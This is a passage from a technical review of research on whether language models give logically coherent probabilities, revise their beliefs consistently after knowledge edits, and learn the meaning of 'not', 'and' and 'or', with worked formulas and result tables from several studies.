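The failure rates for separate conversations are hard to interpret because even tiny deviations counted as failures, and the answers varied somewhat at random. The test of stricter claims also compared six thresholds per scenario, which makes fifteen pairs, so even slight noise would often produce a failure. But some errors were large. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35 per cent chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88 per cent chance of none. It also gave Russia a 60 per cent chance of controlling at least 70 per cent of the Donbas at the end of October, and an 80 per cent chance of controlling at least 75 per cent.

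Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the basic rules but have no shared set of beliefs to draw on across conversations. GPT-5's mixed record fits this explanation. In the election experiment by Imannezhad and colleagues, it made its errors on questions about two states, and its earlier answers about single states were probably no longer in its context for most of those questions. The results from separate conversations are the relevant ones for someone who asks one question at a time.

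### Inferring an unstated fact

A harder test requires the model to infer something that the prompt leaves open. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven frontier models short sets of records and asked several questions about each, always in separate calls. In one example, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Each newspaper is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from its past reports. The law of total probability connects the answers:

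p(closes) = p(careful) × p(closes if careful) + p(careless) × p(closes if careless).

For one newspaper, the correct values are 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model can be coherent without giving these values, as long as its direct answer about the plant matches the result of putting its other four answers into the formula. The residual is the difference in log-odds between the direct answer and that result. For probabilities near one half, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

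A residual can arise in two ways. If a model's answers change with the wording of the question, residuals will scatter around zero even when its underlying judgments agree. If the judgments conflict, the residual will stay on one side of zero however the question is phrased. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate these cases. Residuals of +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 average zero and suggest noise, while +0.3, +0.2 and +0.4 suggest persistent incoherence. Three wordings don't cancel all the noise, so the calculation removes what is left:

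persistent² = average of (mean residual per case)² − noise²/3.

The table shows the results in log-odds. The last column covers only fictional claims that combine several sub-claims, with evidence described in words instead of numbers.

| Model | Average residual | Persistent part | Rewording noise | Residual on compound claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
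| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with direct answers that differed from their own calculations by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average residual, but averaging over several wordings would remove much of GLM's incoherence and little of the persistent part of Gemini's.

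The figures for persistent incoherence are uncertain because they come from only 83 cases. Potash established persistent incoherence for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, but not for the other three models. The estimate for Opus is zero, but its 95 per cent confidence interval reaches 0.14, so Opus isn't necessarily better than GPT-6.1 Sol on this measure.

### Conjunctions of several claims

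The models were nearly exact when the newspaper and fault-diagnosis problems stated every probability. They also did fairly well when a mechanic described in a log, in words, which of three faults a pump might have. The largest residuals came from the compound claims, such as the claim that a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building and publishes a certain author, who writes about certain subjects. Potash replaced all the names with invented ones so that the models could not answer from memory.

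Such a claim is true only if every sub-claim is true. If the publisher doesn't publish the author, the whole claim has probability 0, and the law of total probability reduces to the product rule:

p(whole claim) = p(sub-claim) × p(whole claim if the sub-claim is true).

Unlike the "and" equation of Hase and colleagues, this rule doesn't assume the parts are independent. In one example, the correct values are 0.487 and 0.939, which multiply to about 0.46. Half of the checks on compound claims used this form, and the other half were about the reliability of a source.

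The models erred in different directions. Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than their other answers implied, which resembles the human habit of overrating conjunctions. Gemini tended to give it a lower probability. Within each model, most of the persistent error also varied from case to case, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it.

Matta and colleagues applied the product rule to facts that a model had to recall. Under this rule, the probability of answering a two-step question correctly should equal the probability of getting the first step right times the probability of getting the second right given the first. When they measured a Qwen model's confidence by repeated sampling, the two sides of this equation differed by 0.257 on average. When the model wrote its confidence as a number, the difference was only 0.060. But it wrote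 numbers close to 1 for nearly everything, and such numbers nearly satisfy the rule regardless of what the model knows.

Matta and colleagues sampled sixteen answers from a model to each of 1,500 factual questions, grouped those with the same meaning, and had the model write its confidence in each. Only one of the different answers to a question can be right, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. The totals differed from 1 by 5.06 on average, so many were far above it, and the model was close to certain of almost any answer it had just given.

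### Turning reasoning on, and reasoning for longer

Models that reasoned for longer were not more coherent in Potash's experiment. The two most coherent models used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900 and came third. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within a single model. Answers to the wording that led to more reasoning were no more or less coherent than answers to the others.

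Filbry and colleagues compared models with reasoning on and off, and found a large difference. One of their tests used twenty questions, a game where a player identifies an animal by asking yes/no questions. They asked each model how likely an animal was to fit all the answers so far, a conjunction that grows with every question, and compared this with the product of the model's probabilities for the separate answers. The two estimates soon diverged without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

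A second test gave models all the numbers needed to calculate how likely each of several invented proteins was to have produced a measurement. In one case with four candidates, the correct probability for the likeliest was 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it. Reasoning was not enough when the calculation had no exact formula. In one such case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a simulation it could not run and gave 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was about 0.26. When it could run code, it gave 0.266.

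The two studies are compatible. All the models in Potash's experiment had reasoning turned on. Some reasoning helps when an answer requires several steps of arithmetic, but more reasoning won't necessarily make separate judgments consistent with each other.

### Does incoherence flag wrong answers?

Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. Some of that correlation is bound to exist, because Joyce's theorem guarantees that every incoherent set of probabilities has a more accurate coherent alternative. Under squared error, moving to the nearest coherent set reduces the error by at least the squared distance between the two sets. In the earlier example of 0.7 and 0.6, the reduction was exactly that squared distance, 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

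The same rule gives a lower limit on how much incoherence worsens a model's Brier score. On average, at least one of Mistral Small 3.2's fourteen answers is about 0.199 away from its nearest coherent value. This alone adds at least 0.199²/14, or about 0.003, to the model's score, which is at least a seventh of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst Brier scores. The full effect could be much larger, since this calculation counts only one wrong answer out of fourteen.

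The link between breaking a consistency rule and forecasting less accurately is stronger for some rules than for others. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* compared violations with Brier scores across a range of forecasters. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters that broke the rule more badly also tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
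|---|---|---|
| p(A) × p(B if A) = p(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Limits on "and" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Inclusion–exclusion | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Limits on "or" | 0.14 | −0.24 |

With so few forecasters, the smaller correlations may be due to chance. The large ones are partly due to stronger models being better at both tasks. These correlations don't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. Adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy one rule did not reliably improve them.

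This doesn't contradict Joyce's theorem, which concerns the total error over a set of claims. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a true claim and 0.3 to its negation, the nearest coherent pair is 0.8 and 0.2. The total squared error falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but the probability of the true claim becomes less accurate.

In all seven models, Potash found that incoherence gives users some indication of which answers are wrong. The rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. Answers with a residual above 0.5 had two to five times the average error of those with a residual of 0.1 or less.

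Arithmetic explains part of this too. If a direct answer and the calculated one are 0.5 apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.25 or more. If the two errors were unrelated, similar in size and normally distributed, the arithmetic alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37, only slightly below the lowest that Potash observed. The real baseline could be lower, because a model that misreads the evidence may make the same mistake in both answers, which would leave the residual small even though both answers are wrong.

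The correlation is useful whatever its source, because computing a residual doesn't require knowing the right answer. But a large residual doesn't show whether the direct or the calculated answer is less accurate. When the residual was above 0.5, the calculated answer was closer to the truth in 64 per cent of cases for Gemini but only 28 per cent for Haiku. Over all cases, it was closer less than half the time for every model, so replacing direct answers with calculated ones would not be a safe general rule.

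## An experiment with a model trained from scratch and then edited

Nobody knows exactly what current models learned in training, so their errors are hard to trace to a cause. In 2024, Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by training a very small model from scratch on text they had generated. They then edited the model one fact at a time and checked whether its other answers changed to match.

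Using artificial text also allowed Hase and colleagues to calculate how probable a model should consider each claim after an edit. With real facts, this is often unclear. If someone teaches a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American or both Canadian, and philosophers have no agreed way of deciding between such possibilities.

### The corpus and the model

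The facts come from Wikidata and involve ten relations. Hase and colleagues made five of these depend on the other five. For example, a person's occupation depends on where they were educated, and their citizenship on their place of birth. Someone who attended a certain school of architecture is likely, but not certain, to be an architect. They paired relations that often occur together in Wikidata, so some pairs are odd, such as a time zone that depends on a sport. About 20 per cent of the facts depend on another known fact. The other 80 per cent are basic facts that a model can only memorise.

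From 100,000 facts, Hase and colleagues generated 2.4 million sentences.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Arthur Green occupation architect | 1 million | up to 4 in 10 per fact |
| True/false | "Arthur Green occupation architect" is true | 1 million | at the same rate |
| With "and", "or" or "not" | not "Arthur Green occupation architect" is false | 400,000 | none |

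The errors are deliberate. Each fact has ten atomic sentences, and at least six of them name the correct object. For example, seven might give Arthur Green's occupation as architect and three as carpenter. The ten true/false sentences about a fact have the same error rate, so seven would mark "Arthur Green occupation architect" as true and three as false. The compound sentences always have the correct label, because Hase and colleagues wanted to make the connectives easier to learn.

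The corpus has 204 million tokens. The model, a scaled-down version of Mistral 7B, has 83 million weights, about 325 times fewer than Qwen3.8-27B. It trained for about 24 hours on one graphics card, processing one billion tokens, or five passes through the corpus. After training, its most likely completion was correct for over 90 per cent of the facts, and it had also memorised the true/false and compound sentences.

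### A reference agent that counts

To find out what a rational believer would conclude from the same text, Hase and colleagues built a statistical model that serves as an ideal Bayesian agent. It bases its degrees of belief on counts:

p(object) = (1 + sentences naming that object) / (number of possible objects + all sentences about that fact)

Suppose there are only three occupations, and the corpus makes Green an architect seven times, a carpenter three times and a teacher never. The agent gives "architect" a probability of 8/13, or about 0.62, "carpenter" 4/13 and "teacher" 1/13. The 1 in the formula keeps an occupation from getting a probability of zero just because no sentence mentions it.

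Hase and colleagues treat an edit as extra evidence and give it the smallest weight that raises the probability of the new answer to at least 0.95. For the agent to believe that Green is a carpenter, the edit must count as 167 more sentences, since (4 + 167)/(13 + 167) = 0.95.

For a fact that depends on another, the agent averages over the possibilities. Suppose that 70 per cent of people from the school of architecture are architects, compared with 5 per cent of people from a law school. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that Green attended the school of architecture and otherwise thinks he attended the law school, his probability of being an architect is

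0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.635.

An edit then makes the agent 95 per cent sure that he attended the law school, and the probability falls to

0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0825.

### The edit

Each layer of the network contains large tables of weights, called matrices. In this model, the type of matrix that Hase and colleagues edited has 512 rows and 2,048 columns, so it contains over a million weights. They did not change these weights independently. Instead they used a rank-one change, which is built from one list of 512 numbers, u, and another of 2,048 numbers, v. Each weight changes by the product of one number from each list. If the matrix receives the input x, its output changes by

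u × (v · x),

where v · x is a single number that measures how closely x matches v. The edit therefore always pushes the output along the same direction, and only the strength of the push depends on the input.

The numbers in u and v come from 40 gradient steps, which are small adjustments meant only to make the new object more likely after the subject and relation. The procedure uses no true/false sentences, negations or related facts.

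Hase and colleagues generated 5,000 test cases. About half of the edits confirmed a fact in the corpus, and the other half contradicted one.

### One edit and its effects

One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education from "scions", as given in the corpus, to "san salvador university". The model then gave the new university a high probability as the completion of "Grace Stone Coates educated at". But when it received the whole sentence as a quotation, it still did not believe that the sentence was true. The new university should also have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make this change.

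The averages over all the edits look similar. The new object became the most likely completion after every edit. Accuracy on facts about other people and things hardly changed, going from 92 to 91 per cent when the relation was the same as in the edit. The table shows the average errors on the four logical checks, where 0 is best.

| Check | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | 0.40 | 0.52 |
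| Not | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| And | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Or | 0.21 | 0.21 |

These are poor scores even before editing. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would do better on "not" and "and".

### Why only the true/false gap grew

The edit raises the completion probability in the true/false check almost to 1. If the probability of "True" doesn't change, the gap between the two will usually widen. Suppose a model gives "carpenter" a probability of 0.1 as Green's occupation and gives "True" a probability of 0.2 after the corresponding sentence, a gap of 0.1. If an edit raises the completion probability to 0.98 and changes nothing else, the gap grows to 0.78.

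The same edit would have shrunk the gap from 0.7 to 0.18 if the model had given "True" a probability of 0.8. When an edit doesn't change the probability of "True", the gap grows if that probability is below the midpoint between the old and new completion probabilities. An edit that confirms a known fact usually meets this condition. For example, if both probabilities start at 0.7, raising the completion probability to 1 creates a gap of 0.3.

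The growth from 0.40 to 0.52 is therefore expected from an edit that affects only completions. It shows that the change didn't carry over properly to the true/false answers, but it doesn't mean that the edit damaged the model's logic.

After editing, the model's completion probabilities were within 0.05 of the agent's on average, and the agent's were at least 0.95. The average gap on the true/false answers was 0.52, so the model must have given "True" an average probability of between about 0.4 and 0.6, compared with at least 0.95 for the agent.

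The other three checks compare only probabilities of "True" with one another, so they can't detect whether an edit changed those probabilities. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.2 for a claim and 0.8 for its negation. If an edit makes the claim a near-certain completion without affecting either number, the negation gap stays at 0. A perfect edit would raise the 0.2 to 0.95 and lower the 0.8 to 0.05, and the gap would still be 0. The nearly constant scores for "not", "and" and "or" are therefore no evidence that the edits either preserved or harmed the model's logic.

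### Facts that should have changed as a consequence

For some edits, the reference agent also changes its answer about a related fact, as it did with Coates's occupation. The model's answers to these related questions agreed with the agent's 97 per cent of the time before the edits and 1 per cent afterwards. Agreement fell because the model mostly kept its old answers while the agent gave new ones. A model that never changed its answers would score almost the same.

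The probabilities show the same pattern, with the average distance between the model's and the agent's rising from 0.34 to 0.59 on these related facts.

Hase and colleagues conclude that the edits completely failed to generalise to such consequences. This failure is less surprising given how the experiment was set up. Hase and colleagues built into the agent which relations depend on which, but the language model would have had to discover this from the text. It had little need to, since it could memorise each person's occupation separately. It could have reached its 97 per cent accuracy before editing without ever learning that occupations depend on schools. One could check this by adding new people to the corpus with only their schools, then asking the model for their occupations.

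The other is the agent's own rule. The agent works out Green's occupation only from his probable schools and the jobs of everyone who went to them, and gives no special weight to the ten sentences about Green's own occupation. This is correct in the artificial world, where each sentence about a dependent fact is a fresh draw from the distribution for that school. It would be a strange way to reason in ordinary life, where someone who has often read that Green is an architect, and then learns that he studied law, should probably still believe he is an architect. A model trained on ordinary text might therefore be right to resist many of the changes the agent makes.

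A Bayesian agent is a less reliable standard when its assumptions are wrong. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* compared ways of having language models update on evidence and found that learned rules of thumb often led to better task results than exact Bayesian updating. According to the study, this suggests that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world were wrong. In the artificial world, the agent's assumptions are correct by design, so it is a fair standard there, but results from that comparison may not carry over to real facts.

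Hase and colleagues also suggest a reason why an edit to any language model might not spread to its other beliefs. Pretraining uses a fixed collection of text, and human feedback uses a fixed set of ratings. Neither requires a model to take in a new fact and adjust its other beliefs, so the model may not have learned a way of revising beliefs that a few more steps of the same kind of training could trigger. However, they mention a finding that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved useful for predicting later text, which suggests that models have some ability to weigh evidence.

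### Did the model learn "not", "and" and "or"?

Hase and colleagues write that their model memorised the compound sentences but does not appear to have learned what the connectives mean. Their evidence is the model's errors on the logical checks. However, many of these errors could have come from the corpus, because its true/false sentences contain mistakes and its compound sentences don't.

If the corpus marks a correct fact A as true seven times in ten and always marks "not A" as false, a model that reproduces these labels exactly will give A a probability of 0.7 and "not A" a probability of 0, for a negation gap of 0.3. Such a model also makes errors with "and" and "or". The table shows its errors for two correct, unrelated facts that are each marked true seven times in ten.

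| Compound claim | Probability learned from the labels | Probability the check requires | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| not A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| A or B | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Seven in ten is a realistic figure. Hase and colleagues gave the correct object a probability of at least 0.6 and rejected any set of ten sentences in which fewer than six contained it. At the lowest permitted probability, the average is almost exactly seven correct sentences. Higher probabilities give more correct sentences and a smaller negation gap, so the mistakes in the labels could produce a gap of about the reported average, 0.22.

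The reported errors can't be compared with the table row by row, because the tests also included incorrect claims, which follow a different pattern. If A and B are both wrong, for example, "or" can have the larger error. But for correct facts, the labels would make "and" harder than "or", and the reported scores follow the same order.

Training even penalised coherence. Suppose the corpus contains ten true/false sentences about A, seven of them marked true, and one sentence that marks "not A" as false. Eight of these eleven labels favour A, so the best coherent answers are probabilities of 8/11 for A and 3/11 for "not A". The training loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities given to the labels. It is 6.45 for these answers, but only 6.11 for 0.7 for A and 0 for "not A", which are incoherent because they don't add up to 1. Even a model that understood "not" perfectly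 would therefore have had a reason to give the incoherent answers.

The reference agent doesn't have this problem. Hase and colleagues built in the knowledge that compound sentences are never wrong, so the agent can use a reliable "not A is false" to correct its belief in A. Training rewarded the language model for reproducing the mistakes in the true/false sentences as well.

The negation gap can be smaller for the worse of two models. If the corpus marks A as true six times in ten, a model that has learned the labels gives A 0.6 and "not A" 0, so its gap is 0.4. A model that ignores the word "not" gives both 0.6, so its gap is 0.2.

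Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because there were only four compound sentences per fact. If the three connectives were about equally common, there were about 1.3 negations per fact, some of them with the wrong object, so the model can't have seen the negation of every claim in the tests. It also can't have seen most of the pairs of facts that the tests joined with "and" or "or", because Hase and colleagues chose the second fact at random. To answer the unseen cases, it had to extend a pattern from other sentences. But the label mistakes affect a model that extends the right pattern just as much as one that memorises, because the right pattern still gives compound claims probabilities near 0 or 1 while the atomic claims stay near 0.7.

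The checks for "and" and "or" also assume independence. Without independence, coherent answers can be off by up to 0.25, but the model's error on "and" was 0.34, so its answers were incoherent. This conclusion is weaker than the one about meaning, because the contradictory labels could have caused this kind of incoherence.

### An apparent slip in the description of "not"

The appendix describes two types of negated sentence, one with the correct object and one with a wrong object, and labels both "false". The second type should be labeled "true", because if Green is an architect, it is true that he is not a carpenter. If the corpus contained this error, the model would have learned that anything beginning with "not" is false, and the negation test would be meaningless.

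The results suggest that the error is only in the description. After editing, the model gave "True" an average probability of about 0.4 to 0.6 for the claims in the edits. If it had given every negation a probability near 0, the average negation gap would have been at least 0.4. The reported gap was 0.23, so the model must have given many negations a substantial probability of being true.

### The evidence that remains

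The true/false result is the hardest to explain. For a correct fact, the atomic and true/false sentences contain mistakes at the same rate. A model that memorised both kinds of sentence would give a probability of 0.7 to both the correct completion and "True", so the gap between the two probabilities would be 0. The measured gap was 0.40 even before editing.

About half of the edits named a wrong object. The model may never have been trained on true/false sentences matching these claims, in which case it would have had to work out the answers from the facts it had memorised. If the gap was 0 for all the correct claims, it must have averaged about 0.8 for the wrong ones. Regardless of how the errors were divided between the two groups, the model's judgements of whether a sentence is true often did not match the text it would generate itself.

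The experiment also shows that changing a model's completion does not necessarily change its answer to a direct question about the same fact. This result does not depend on whether the model understood connectives, because the sentence it had to judge contained none.

It is unclear whether the model learned "not", "and" and "or". Repeating the experiment with correct labels on all the true/false sentences could help answer this. A model that learned those labels perfectly would be coherent, so any errors would come from the model rather than the labels. Another test would be to withhold some compound sentences from training and count how often the model labels them correctly, separately for each combination of true and false parts. A model that ignored "not" would get most negations wrong, even if its negation gap were small.

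### Would a larger model do better?

Hase and colleagues say that their model is too small to have some of the basic logical abilities of larger ones, and that edits might work better in a larger model. Later studies give some support to the first point. Imran, Atkinson and colleagues found that larger models follow Bayes' theorem more closely when responding to evidence in the prompt.

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tested how seven large models revise their beliefs in 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. It is named after a 1985 theory of belief revision by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, in which a rational agent accepts new information, keeps its beliefs consistent and changes no more than it has to. The large models nearly always accepted the new information and remained consistent, but they often changed unrelated beliefs. When problems required several revisions in a row,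 they also kept claims they should have withdrawn. Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over a series of revisions.

The small edited model left unrelated facts alone but failed to change the related ones, which is almost the opposite of the large models' fault. The difference may come from the method as much as from model size, since the large models received the new information in the prompt and could read it next to the old.

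## Why a model can memorise compound sentences without learning the connectives

The small model that Hase and colleagues trained memorised its compound sentences, apparently without learning what "not", "and" and "or" mean. This is possible because the training loss depends only on the probabilities the model outputs, not on how it computes them. If the corpus labels 'not "Arthur Green occupation architect"' as false, the loss on that label is close to 0 whenever the model gives "false" a probability close to 1.

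### Looking an answer up or computing it

The network can label a compound sentence by lookup, storing a label for the whole sentence the same way it stores Green's occupation. Computing the label takes more steps. For "not A", the network has to retrieve whether A is true and then reverse the answer. For "A and B", it has to retrieve two facts, keep them apart and combine them as the truth table requires. The number of layers is fixed, so retrieval must finish early enough for later layers to use the results.

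A lookup needs storage for every sentence, while a rule needs the same number of weights for ten sentences as for a billion. Suppose that storing one label takes 20 weights and a working rule for "and" takes 100,000. Lookup then uses fewer weights for fewer than 5,000 sentences. Nobody knows the real figures, but lookup has the advantage when the corpus contains few different examples of each pattern, when the model has many weights per fact, and when training never requires the model to judge a new combination.

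All of this applies to the experiment by Hase and colleagues. Their model had about 200 weights for each of its 400,000 compound sentences and saw each one five times. The 100,000 facts can form about 5 billion pairs, far too many for the model to store, but the training data included only a tiny fraction of them.

Testing a model on compounds of known facts that were withheld from training distinguishes memorisation from learning the connectives. A model that only memorised labels has none for these compounds, whereas one that learned the rules can apply them as well as before. A single overall score can still mislead, since always answering "false" is right in three of the four rows of the truth table for "and".

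### Applying rules to remembered facts

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, tested this by training BERT, a model that fills in a missing word, from scratch on artificial facts. Each corpus followed one rule, and they held back some of the facts that the rule implies. For example, the model might see in training that Jupiter is big and later have to complete "Jupiter is not". The prompt didn't repeat the first fact, so the model had to remember it. The table shows the share of correct completions.

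| Rule | Example | Facts in training | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle, so Michelle married Barack | 99.97% | 98.40% |
| Equivalence | birds can fly, so birds are able to fly | 99.95% | 98.28% |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 99.99% | 87.21% |
| Implication | dogs are mammals, so dogs have hair | 100.00% | 80.53% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 99.98% | 20.54% |
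| Composition | leopards are faster than sheep and sheep than snails, so leopards are faster than snails | 99.98% | 0.01% |

The training scores are almost identical, so they don't show which rules the model learned. Negation was hard partly because the corpus had 1,000 attributes, arranged in pairs of opposites. When Kassner and colleagues cut the number to 125, so that each pair came up more often, the model could apply negation to held-out facts. The model also did best on negation when it had only four layers. Both results fit the idea that a model is more likely to memorise when it has few examples of each pattern and many spare weights.

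A further experiment used a one-layer model too small to store its whole corpus. The model remembered facts that fitted a pattern shared by many similar things better than it remembered exceptions.

The low score for negation may exaggerate the difficulty of "not". The model had to learn which attributes are opposites as well as what "not" does, whereas true/false sentences only require reversing the answer. Composition is harder than "and" because a sentence of the form "A and B" states both facts, while composition requires the model to find the link between them. The model did learn composition once the corpus included additional facts that gave more context.

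Success on held-out facts can also be misleading. The model scored 98 per cent on symmetry because it treated nearly every relation as symmetric, including the half that Kassner and colleagues had filled with random facts. Even after they added relations that were clearly not symmetric, its predictions reflected this in only 15 per cent of held-out cases. A fair test of whether a model has learned a rule therefore needs to include cases where the rule doesn't apply.

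### Computing without remembering

In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) used a task that doesn't require remembering facts. They gave models a logical formula and asked for truth values that make it true. For "not a, and (b or c)", a correct answer is that a is false and b is true. Their main model was a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but it had only 1.8 million weights.

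The model gave correct answers for 94 per cent of formulas it had not seen in training and for almost the same share of the training formulas, so it wasn't relying on stored answers. The task is easier than it sounds, since randomly chosen truth values for all the variables satisfy the average formula half the time.

Langedijk and colleagues then trained new models, each on data that lacked one pattern. For example, they replaced every "not (A or B)" with the equivalent "not A and not B", so the models still saw formulas with the same solutions. A model that had learned a general rule for "not" should have been able to handle formulas containing the missing pattern.

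Transformers could handle "not" in front of the variable b even when that pattern was missing from their training data, because they extended it from other variables. But they failed when "not" came before a connective that was never negated in training. A model trained without any negated "and" answered "not (e and b)" by making both variables true, which is a solution to "e and b". When Langedijk and colleagues deleted the "not", standard Transformers often gave the same answer as before.

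Giving the network information about the formula's structure helped with a negated "and". A recurrent network, which reads the formula one symbol at a time, did best with a negated exclusive "or". No network trained without formulas of the form "not (A or B)" could solve even "not (a or b)", where both variables must be false.

Langedijk and colleagues conclude that a Transformer learns a separate negation for each connective. Each negation works on new formulas but not on new connectives, so it is more general than lookup but less general than a rule for all connectives. Ordinary text contains "not" in front of many kinds of phrase, so a language model could learn the common combinations one by one and pass any test built from them.

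### Telling "and" from "or" by their use

In these formulas, the correct answers show what each connective does. Plain text may offer much less help. Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021), in *AND does not mean OR*, trained small models on four artificial corpora to see what they could learn from text alone:

1. The first contained any grammatical formula.
2. The second left out contradictions, such as "A and not A".
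3. The third contained the shortest formula that was true in some chosen situations and false in others, as if a speaker wanted to be informative.
4. The fourth was like the second, but it listed truth values for the variables after each formula.

The first corpus contains hardly any clue to the difference between "and" and "or", because the grammar allows them in the same places. The second contains a weak clue, because "A or not A" can appear in it but "A and not A" can't.

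Each connective had five interchangeable symbols. Traylor and colleagues checked whether the models' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each symbol at the input) were similar across the five symbols for "and" and different from those for "or". Nearly all the models separated "not" from the other two connectives, but grammar alone is enough to do this, because "not" takes one formula and the others take two. Only one model, a small Transformer trained on the corpus with truth values, fully separated "and" from "or".

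Traylor and colleagues examined only the embeddings, and they call their results suggestive rather than conclusive. A network could process "and" and "or" differently in later layers even if the two words had similar embeddings.

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 86.8 million weights on statements that two formulas have the same value, such as "(true and false) = (false or false)". The training data included no direct statements that a formula was true, but the model gave the right value for 97 per cent of unseen formulas, averaged over five ways of asking.

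The success depended on which statements the corpus contained. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to judge from the model's activations whether two formulas were equal. The classifier did no better than guessing unless the corpus also contained statements that a formula equals itself. Its accuracy was 93 per cent with these statements, and 99 per cent when every statement appeared in both orders. The model therefore had to learn what "=" means from the corpus before it could learn the connectives.

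Wu and colleagues then changed the language so that "not" could also alter the meaning of "true" or "false" elsewhere in the formula. The classifier's accuracy fell from 99 to 80 per cent. The model's own answers were right 91 per cent of the time on average, but their accuracy varied much more with how the question was asked. The meaning of an English word often depends on its context, so the 97 per cent probably overstates accuracy on ordinary text.

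### Can text contain enough information?

A dispute about whether text alone can teach meaning underlies these experiments. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that it can't, because meaning connects sentences to something outside the text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, reply that people choose their sentences for reasons, and these reasons leave traces in the text. They prove that under certain assumptions the probabilities of texts are enough to determine whether one sentence entails another.

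Their simplest case assumes a speaker who picks true sentences at random. A sentence x then entails y exactly when

p(x followed by y) = p(x followed by x).

Suppose a speaker says two sentences, each chosen from "A", "B", "A and B" and "A or B". Three situations are equally likely: both A and B are true, only A is true, or only B is true. All four sentences are true in the first situation, and two are true in each of the others.

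| First sentence | Followed by "A" | Followed by itself |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" | 1/3 × 1/16 = 0.021 | 1/3 × 1/16 = 0.021 |
| "A or B" | 1/3 × (1/16 + 1/4) = 0.104 | 1/3 × (1/16 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 0.188 |

The two numbers are equal for "A and B", which entails A, but not for "A or B", which doesn't. They differ for "A or B" because, when only B is true, the speaker can repeat "A or B" but can't say "A". A perfect model of such text would therefore encode the difference between "and" and "or" without being explicitly trained on it.

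Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The main theorem assumes cooperative speakers, following the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to be informative and brief. Such speakers avoid saying what their listener already knows, and x entails y exactly when

p(x followed by y) / p(x and nothing more) = p(y followed by y) / p(y and nothing more).

In words, y is as redundant after x as it would be after y itself.

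The theorem concerns an ideal model that assigns every text its exact probability. Counting sentences in a real corpus gives only estimates, and Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen calculate that this approach would require a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of texts absent from its training data, but the formula requires the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. People hardly ever do this, so training does little to make the model's estimate of that probability accurate.

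Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the formula to real models as large as Llama 2 70B. On general collections of sentence pairs, it distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance, but in the wrong direction, because sentences entailed by the previous one were more likely than the theory predicts.

The reason seems to be that people repeat themselves. Depending on the source, between about one sentence in 400 and one in 50 followed logically from the five sentences before it. If speakers avoided redundancy, the figure should be at most about one in 22,000. But for artificial sentence pairs that tested "and" and "or", the formula worked better in its original direction. This is some evidence that the probabilities a large model assigns to text reflect what these words entail, but it doesn't show that the model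 would use the words correctly when answering a question.

An earlier proof, in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021), suggests the opposite. It concerns a learner that can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. A finite number of questions is enough to learn which expressions are equivalent if every expression has one fixed value, but may not be enough if values depend on context.

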